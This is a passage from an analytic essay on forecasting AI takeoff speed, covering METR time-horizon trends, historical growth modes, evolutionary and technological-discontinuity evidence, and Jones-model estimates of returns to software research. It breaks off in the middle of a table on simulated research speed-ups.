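Hanson's own forecasts have varied more than this. In June 1998 his announcement *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) gave a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about fifty years. The summary of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* gives a doubling time of "days" and calls this a weak suggestion. By 2008 his figure was a week to a month. He derived all of these from the same historical pattern, and such variation is to be expected when extrapolating from two or three events.

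Whether growth followed one accelerating curve or a series of separate jumps affects what to expect now. If growth accelerated smoothly, the steady growth since the late nineteenth century is a departure that needs explaining, as Davidson does with births. If history consists of separate periods, steady growth is normal until something on the scale of farming or industry arrives. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the second reading raises the question of whether a still faster period is possible. That reading does little to answer the question, since the earlier changes involved new ways of living that nobody could have deduced from previous growth rates.

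The records are too poor to settle the matter. Farming economies took about a thousand years to double, on Hanson's figures. If a historian's estimate of output at the end of such a millennium is wrong by a factor of two, the record will show either no growth or two doublings, which is enough to create a jump or hide one. Roodman, whose paper contains the most elaborate statistics in this literature, wrote in the same forum comment that the data are so bad that it isn't obvious his kind of mathematics gives more insight than verbal debate.

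### Extending the trend in time horizons

The most influential black-box forecast of AI itself extrapolates the growth of time horizons without relying on a theory of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's statistical model estimates each system's horizon without using its release date. The exponential trend appears only when someone plots those estimates against release dates.

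The doubling time depends on where the fit begins. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

If the horizon was 27 hours on 20 November 2026, it would have to grow about 74-fold, or 6.2 doublings, to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months. Reaching a 40-year career of 80,000 hours would take 11.5 doublings. The table gives the dates for several doubling times.

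| Doubling time | One working year | A 40-year career |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | March 2030 | January 2033 |
| 131 days | February 2029 | January 2031 |
| 3.6 months | October 2028 | May 2030 |
| 89 days | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% longer than the last | April 2029 | November 2032 |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | April 2028 | December 2028 |

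The last row is hyperbolic. Its doublings add up to 3.6/0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029, three years after the start. A 10% change in doubling time from one doubling to the next would be hard to detect after only two or three doublings, but the last two rows reach the 40-year target almost four years apart.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that in METR's original 2025 analysis, an exponential fitted the systems released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Later fits have shorter doubling times, which could mean either that each doubling takes less time than the last or that progress switched once to a faster exponential. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, favoured the explanation that the speed-up was temporary. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027,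 because reinforcement learning would by then take up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November estimate shows no return to the old pace so far.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. When GPT-5 appeared that August, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario's curve required a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Catching up would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. In early 2026, the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revised a forecast upward. Its author no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. METR's November figure of 27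 hours is close to the 24 hours the author had thought too low, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

Errors in the level of the time horizons affect the forecast date less than errors in their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast date by a little over four months at the current pace.

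A more serious problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty might level off again for longer tasks, or rise unusually fast, and forecasters could not predict either from a curve fitted to short tasks.

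The horizon may also be the wrong series for a forecast about research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for real work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, every forecast date for real work would be about five doublings, or a year and a half, later. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean the benchmark's doubling time is also too short for real work.

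### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Hanson defends extrapolation with an idea from psychology called the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the present one. In Yudkowsky's example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture where and how they will shop, which makes them more optimistic. Hanson thinks forecasters of takeoff make the same mistake when they imagine how an AI might improve itself instead of extrapolating from past changes in the growth rate, which can at least be measured. He writes that it is "way too easy" to invent mechanisms and abstractions, so people should test them first on familiar matters, where evidence is plentiful.

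Yudkowsky's reply draws on the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. When the US Federal Reserve tried to reduce unemployment by no longer restraining inflation, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship observed under one policy can fail under another, because it depends on how people behave and they respond to the policy. A forecaster should therefore model whatever stays the same when the policy changes.

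Yudkowsky considers Moore's Law such a relationship. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the old schedule. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep Moore's Law going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, because engineers produce the doublings and faster engineers should produce them sooner. If researchers run on the computers they design and the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the one after that takes 4.5, and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't offer this as a quantitative forecast, since factories and physical limits would intervene. But he thinks it shows that doublings would come faster than the old trend unless chips became harder to design just as AIs began designing them.

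Someone who trusts the measured curve can object that nobody has measured the "difficulty" of designing a chip, and that models built on other unobserved quantities would give different answers. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but replies with the extreme case of a mind running a million times faster than a human brain. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange to expect it to take the usual 18 months to design the next chip.

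He also objects that users of the outside view choose different sets of similar cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which has come true. Each choice seemed obvious to the person who made it, and the method has no rule for deciding between them.

Hanson's approach works best when many past cases closely resemble the new one and the forecast covers a short period. The next one or two doublings of the time horizon meet these conditions fairly well, because much the same companies will be using much the same methods. The next change in world growth does not meet them, because it has only three loosely similar precedents, spread over about two million years. Hanson's warning about invented mechanisms still applies there, but it is an equally good reason not to be confident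 in a doubling time of a week to a month.

Yudkowsky is right when the forecast period includes a change in whatever produced the trend. Takeoff forecasts nearly always include such a change, because they concern what happens when AI replaces the human researchers whose work produced the earlier data. This change may already have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier pace (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. A curve fitted only to the earlier period would not have predicted this increase.

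But the Lucas critique can also imply slower growth. Von Foerster's curve failed because the cause of the growth it described changed, and population growth then fell below the curve. Faster researchers push the AI trend up, while a slowdown in spending on chips would push it down, and the fitted curve includes neither effect. To know which effect is larger, a forecaster has to estimate how much progress additional research produces and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

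## Evidence from evolution and past technologies

Some forecasters study earlier improvements in intelligence or technology to estimate how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The most discussed cases are the evolution of the human brain and sudden advances in engineering. Neither involved a machine that redesigned itself, so drawing a conclusion about AI always requires an extra step, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

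### Brain size and the pace of evolution

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, an increase that took about five million years. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against the idea that each equal step in intelligence might need ten times as much computing power as the last, which is a common reason for expecting AI progress to taper off. Two such steps would have required a brain a hundred times as large, instead of four times.

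He thinks most of the difference between chimpanzee and human brains lies in their algorithms, meaning the way they process information, and he doesn't claim that enlarging a chimpanzee's brain would make it human. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, our ancestors would probably have evolved human intelligence much sooner.

Brain size is indirect evidence about the value of better algorithms. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, or extra neurons added little thinking, natural selection would favour saving the energy, and the brain would shrink. Over most of human ancestry the brain grew, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky admits that this is almost no evidence of how large the returns were.

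Yudkowsky bases his argument about speed on dates from human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer. Natural selection also did not get better at improving brains as brains improved. An AI working on its own design would get better at that work, so Yudkowsky expects an explosion if its improvements get harder at the same rate.

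The argument's weak point is its assumption that the two intervals contain similar amounts of improvement. Yudkowsky himself notes that someone could have picked three convenient fossils. He answers that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throats suited to speech suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress. He adds that if returns had diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. But there is no agreed scale of intelligence, so whether progress looks steady depends partly on the scale chosen.

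Selection for intelligence may also have become more intense, in which case the later interval contains more evolutionary effort per year. Yudkowsky uses a result from population genetics to limit this possibility. If a mutation raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N, then

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2·ln(N)/s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. Evolution would therefore have almost stopped if the advantage from each mutation had fallen very far. However, the formula measures advantage in offspring, not intelligence. If people strongly preferred the cleverest available partner, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought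 many more children, which would hide diminishing returns.

Selection also biases this evidence, because nobody exists to study the planets on which intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes ten or a hundred hours. The lucky few who finish will have spent an average of about an hour on each lock, however hard it was. By the same reasoning, the very improbable steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. The change from early hominids to humans took only a few million years, which is too short for one of these steps, so this kind of luck probably doesn't explain it.

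### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees very quickly, but not that AI will advance as abruptly. He argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for inventing technology, doing science or passing on culture, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at all of these. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should make the easy improvements as they go.

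This is part of Christiano's wider case for gradual change, which is that it's usually easier to build a worse version of something first, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. An AI as limited as a chimpanzee might do little for the economy, but he thinks a system that developers had optimised for usefulness would be nothing like a chimpanzee.

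The post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* disputes both halves of this reply. It gives only 50% confidence to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to AI. Culture may have been of little use to animals until their other abilities were good enough. If each animal has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten animals on average before one gets it wrong. At 95% the average is twenty, and at 99% it is a hundred. Gradual improvements in memory or attention could therefore make culture valuable quite suddenly, whatever evolution was selecting for.

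People also overlook important ideas. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early versions. If an idea multiplies the value of computing power, finding it late produces a bigger jump, because more computing power is available by then. Developers choose a training goal and rely on the training process to build the skills. If they can't specify the abilities they want, they could miss an important one, much as evolution did. The post's author nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

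Culture is a more basic problem for any argument from human evolution. Pope emphasises in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. Humans can keep what their predecessors discovered. If writing and large populations explain more of the Moon landing, better brains explain less of it. A species can also start accumulating knowledge only once, and today's AI systems already have much of the gain from doing so because they learn from the writings of billions of people.

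Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold, because they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, while an AI could copy itself along with everything it knows. He also gives the counterargument that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. The human record isn't enough to settle this, because it contains only one crossing of the threshold and no example of the next stage. It is evidence against the view that higher intelligence always needs exponentially more hardware, but it doesn't give a growth rate to use in a forecast.

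### Sudden jumps in technology

Technology offers many more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) searched for abrupt advances and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention raises it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. They called a jump "robust" if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

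The researchers offered the public a reward for suggestions and added others from online searches and their own knowledge. They then looked for historical data on a measure related to each suggestion. In 38 trends they found 63 events that caused a jump of at least ten years' progress. Ten of these events produced a large, robust jump, and 12 of the trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump.

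Nuclear weapons are the most famous case of a sudden jump in a technology's performance. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons in 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another eleven doublings at once. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material to work. But it is unclear whether they made explosions cheaper, so the size of the jump depends on whether one measures explosive power by weight or by cost.

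The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. It was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, which put it several centuries ahead of the trend in crossing speed. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane already flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that record-breaking liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead. But aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years before they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles, so all the improvement in speed entered the transatlantic record at once. Similarly, an AI that gradually became more reliable might become able to finish a whole research project unaided, and its earlier improvements would suddenly count for much more.

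The choice of curve also affects how far ahead of its trend a technology appears. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against linear or exponential growth in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years ahead. The warships' growth was closer to hyperbolic, and measured against a hyperbolic curve the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead.

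AI Impacts deliberately looked where it expected to find jumps, so the 32% is not the chance that a given technology will jump. If 12 of 1,000 trends contained a jump, and a search turned up all 12 along with 26 trends without one, the sample would show 32% when the true rate was 1.2%. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound, though it studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

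How technologies are grouped can also distort a base rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post that attempted such an estimate, used some categories as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms, as AI Impacts noted in a comment. A broad category contains many technologies, and a jump in any one of them counts as a jump for the whole category. Forecasters also need a rate for the right length of time. In the AI Impacts sample, an average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump per year, or roughly 1% over a decade, but that average includes thousands of years for which records are sparse.

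The differences within the sample may be more useful than the overall rate. Measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other measures had 0.7. Grace also found fewer jumps in measures close to the main purpose of an activity than in incidental ones. This gives some support to Christiano, since people work hardest on what they care about most. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

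Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. This is only weakly reassuring, because ten years of progress in a fast-moving field is a very large improvement. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. An overnight 243-fold improvement would be only five years ahead of the trend, which is below the study's ten-year threshold.

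### One project or many

A jump in the capability of the world's best AI could leave one developer far ahead or spread quickly to others. Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating this in 2008 and published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a local increase in capability over weeks or hours, after which one AI would be much smarter than anything else around. Hanson expected many contributors to improve AI together and trade their improvements.

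Yudkowsky's later paper argues that the answer depends on whether those behind can acquire the leaders' improvements. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, partly because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they kept falling further behind. AI developers would resemble countries if they published their methods or sold them to one another, and species if the leaders kept their improvements secret or each system's improvements worked only in that system.

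Faster growth also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Suppose the leading project is seven days ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is about 18% more capable. If it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable and might be able to stop the rival from catching up.

The post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sorts the participants' views as follows. In the second row, "jump" excludes any gain from self-improvement.

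| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | yes | yes | no |
| Jump around human-level AI | yes | no | no |
| World economy afterwards | accelerates with no significant doublings on the way | accelerates, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | doubles every few weeks or months |
| Capability spread over many systems | no | yes | yes |

Some of Hanson's predictions have fared badly. He thought that AI able to use CYC, a huge hand-built collection of common-sense facts, would arrive well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. Large language models refute the first claim and make the second look much too confident. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra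 Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers this less likely now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

Yudkowsky thought real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. So far, a large industry has produced the leading systems, with several companies close behind one another. This supports Hanson's view of how AI is made before takeoff, but it doesn't test Yudkowsky's central claim about what happens once an AI can improve itself with little human help.

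Yudkowsky also expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into a fast explosion, with perhaps only a narrow band of steady progress in between. This prediction is now easier to check, and the roughly twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic looks more like steady progress than like getting stuck or exploding. But people still direct much of the research there, so Yudkowsky could reply that these systems are not yet improving themselves in his sense.

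### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling starts. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At the recent rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years.

The table shows two imaginary economies that both start at 100 and first double within a single year in year 6.

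| Year | Growth, slow takeoff | Output | Growth, fast takeoff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 4% | 107 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 6% | 114 |
| 4 | 25% | 166 | 10% | 125 |
| 5 | 40% | 232 | 20% | 150 |
| 6 | 100% | 465 | 100% | 300 |

From the end of year 1 to the end of year 5, output rises by 121% in the slow case and by 46% in the fast one. The economy is larger throughout in the slow case because weaker AI has already changed it a great deal. Its growth rises from 5% to 100% in five years. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be at least moderately fast by that standard.

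Past doublings of economic output mostly pass a general version of the test, in which a doubling in n years must follow an earlier one that took no more than 4n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* finds only two apparent exceptions, a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the spread of farming. A fast takeoff would therefore be unusual but perhaps not unprecedented, though estimates of output that far back are too rough to support a stronger conclusion.

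The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it makes up most of that output. In reply, Christiano considered the simple case where AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. The next table applies his model with human output held constant.

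| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output as a share of human output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | 185% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is close to a tripling of AI output each year. At that rate, total output grows by 98% in the four years before it first doubles in a single year, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the four-year doubling. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the takeoff counts as fast under this test, even though the growth is smoothly exponential.

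Christiano expects the real economy to grow more slowly than this model because people and AI are more productive together than separately, new computers take time to build, and investment can't keep rising at its recent pace. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of the increase in cases close to the dividing line. He became less confident in the test's result, but he still didn't expect the kind of leap Yudkowsky described.

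AI capabilities can also grow faster than economic output if much of the AI labour goes into AI research. Only a small minority of people do AI research, but developers could assign half of all AI labour to it. According to Christiano, AI progress would then speed up noticeably when AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. A workforce of that size would add little to world output, so economic growth could still look ordinary after AI research had begun to accelerate.

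## Returns to research: when a feedback loop speeds up

Most economic models of an intelligence explosion weigh AI's help with research against the growing difficulty of finding improvements. They use an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies.

### The Jones model

Jones's equation describes how quickly technology improves:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

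For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant reflecting their productivity. The exponent λ is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to the number of researchers. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the number of staff is fixed, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. The laboratory would have to hire 78% more researchers to restore it. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because it supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

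### Letting AI supply the researchers

Suppose AI can do all of the research and the laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, C. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is faster than exponential if the exponent on A exceeds 1, meaning λ is greater than β. Forecasters usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research. If research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

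In the example above, r is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency requires 78% more researchers to maintain the pace of progress, and AI supplies 100% more, so progress speeds up. If β were 0.7, each doubling would require 124% more researchers, r would be 0.86 and progress would slow down. Neither δ nor C affects r. Buying more chips speeds up the loop by a fixed multiple, but a single purchase can't turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one.

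Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple numerical example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down.

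Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. This is easy to confuse with the usual r because, in both notations, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 in the usual notation and 1.1 in Ord's.

The next table shows the two examples, each starting with a doubling that takes three months. Each later doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before it when β = 0.5, and 1.07 times as long when β = 0.7.

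| Doublings completed | Efficiency | Time taken, β = 0.5 | Next doubling | Time taken, β = 0.7 | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 months | 0 | 3 months |
| 5 | 32 | 13 months | 2.1 months | 17 months | 4.2 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22 months | 1.5 months | 42 months | 6 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 34 months | 3 weeks | 10 years | 12 months |

Efficiency reaches infinity after about 45 months on the first path and never does on the second. In the first year, though, it rises about 23-fold on the first path and 12-fold on the second. Both rates are far faster than recent progress, so a loop that is already slowing down could still be dangerous.

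The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ − β. *GATE* (2025), a model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, so r is 1.25. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Parker Whitfill of METR, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r 1.39. These values of r are close, but each doubling takes 95% as long as the last with GATE's values and 76% as long with Whitfill's. If the first doubling takes three months, the curves reach infinity after about 56 months and 13 months, respectively. Whitfill's λ is above 1, which would mean that adding researchers makes each of them more productive.

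### Returns in industry and software

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and Cunningham and colleagues summarise their result as showing that steady growth takes ever more research effort. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) quotes their estimate of β for the whole US economy as 3.1. If λ is 1, r is only 0.32, so doubling cumulative research would raise productivity by about 25%.

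Ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. According to Forethought, an earlier report by Davidson found that the cost of computing power historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times per doubling. Both figures may be somewhat too high, but even much lower ones would suggest that a field can need far more researchers every decade and still improve faster than its research effort grows.

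The main source for software is *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The simplest method in it estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 30% a year and effort by 20%, r is about 1.5. This works well when both grow exponentially, but it can mislead when λ is small. The researchers therefore also fitted versions of Jones's equation that include random shocks.

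One of their cases was Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They measured how much less computing power each new version needed to play as well as an older one. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural networks, so the statistical model had to allow for both small fluctuations and sudden jumps.

The table compares their estimates for chess and image recognition with later ones. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published theirs in 2025, and Tadepalli lists them beside his own.

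| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Running AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Erdil and colleagues also obtained central estimates of 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Most central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. The chess estimate is the most precise of the five in the table, and most of its range is below 1.

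These ranges leave out some of the uncertainty, because researchers have to decide whose work to count. Suppose chess programs double in efficiency every year. If a researcher counts only the people working on the leading programs, and that number also doubles every year, r is 1. If the researcher counts everyone who works on game-playing programs, and that number doubles every three years, r is 3. Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of artificial light because they couldn't work out how much research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs to count.

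Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect. That is hard to believe, so the result is better read as a sign that the data contain little information. An estimate of r from such data depends heavily on the assumption that the model is right.

### How fast algorithms are improving

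Estimates of r for AI also depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is disputed. By one measure, the computing power needed to train a model to GPT-2's performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues collected several other estimates, along with figures for staff growth at leading laboratories of two to three times a year. The table shows r for each combination of efficiency growth and staff growth.

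| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r if research effort doubles yearly | r if research effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small scale | 1.5 times | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Initial training, largest scale | 2.5 times | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| Initial training | 3 times | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| All stages of development | 10 times | 3.32 | 2.10 |

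The values in the last two rows cover the same thing but differ almost threefold. For their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. They count computing power for experiments as part of research effort. Leaving it out would credit researchers with progress that came from having more chips.

Some of the measured progress may also depend on growth in computing power. The first two rows of the table come from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that new algorithms saved more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the gains from moving to larger training runs would stop too. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips, and with a fixed stock they might look for different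 ones.

Image recognition gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. OpenAI measured only the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. If research effort grew at the same rate in both periods, using OpenAI's figure would reduce an r of 1.4 to about 0.8.

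Researchers also have to choose whether to measure progress by the compute needed to train AI or the compute needed to run it. The feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run it, which determines how many AI researchers the available chips can run, but most of the data are about training. Suppose a better method gives the same performance from a model half the size, trained on half the data. Training then takes a quarter as much compute, while running the model takes half as much. If all progress were of this kind, an r of 1.4 for training would be only 0.7 for running.

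Tadepalli therefore starts with the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Prices of openly available models suggest that this requirement falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because that figure comes from few models over a short period, he pools it with three estimates of the equivalent decline for training and gets a factor of 2.5. Research staff grow by a factor of about 2.4, so r is 1.07. Using the unpooled figure would make r 1.36.

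Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges, and a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from before AI did much of the research. The share was 0% in the fifth of the simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. He calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

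Forethought's estimate of r relies more on judgement. Eth and Davidson start from the estimates of 1.4 for image recognition and similar or higher for language models. They think r could be up to twice as high if they include techniques applied after initial training, and perhaps twice as high again if they include new abilities. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the data only loosely constrain its size, and any of them could move r across the threshold.

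### Compressing several years of progress into one

An r above 1 does not show how large an explosion would be. In a 2025 follow-up for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what would happen after AI took over all the research at an AI company. They assumed that 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, would replace each human researcher, and that the number of chips would stay fixed. They drew four inputs at random for each run.

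| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
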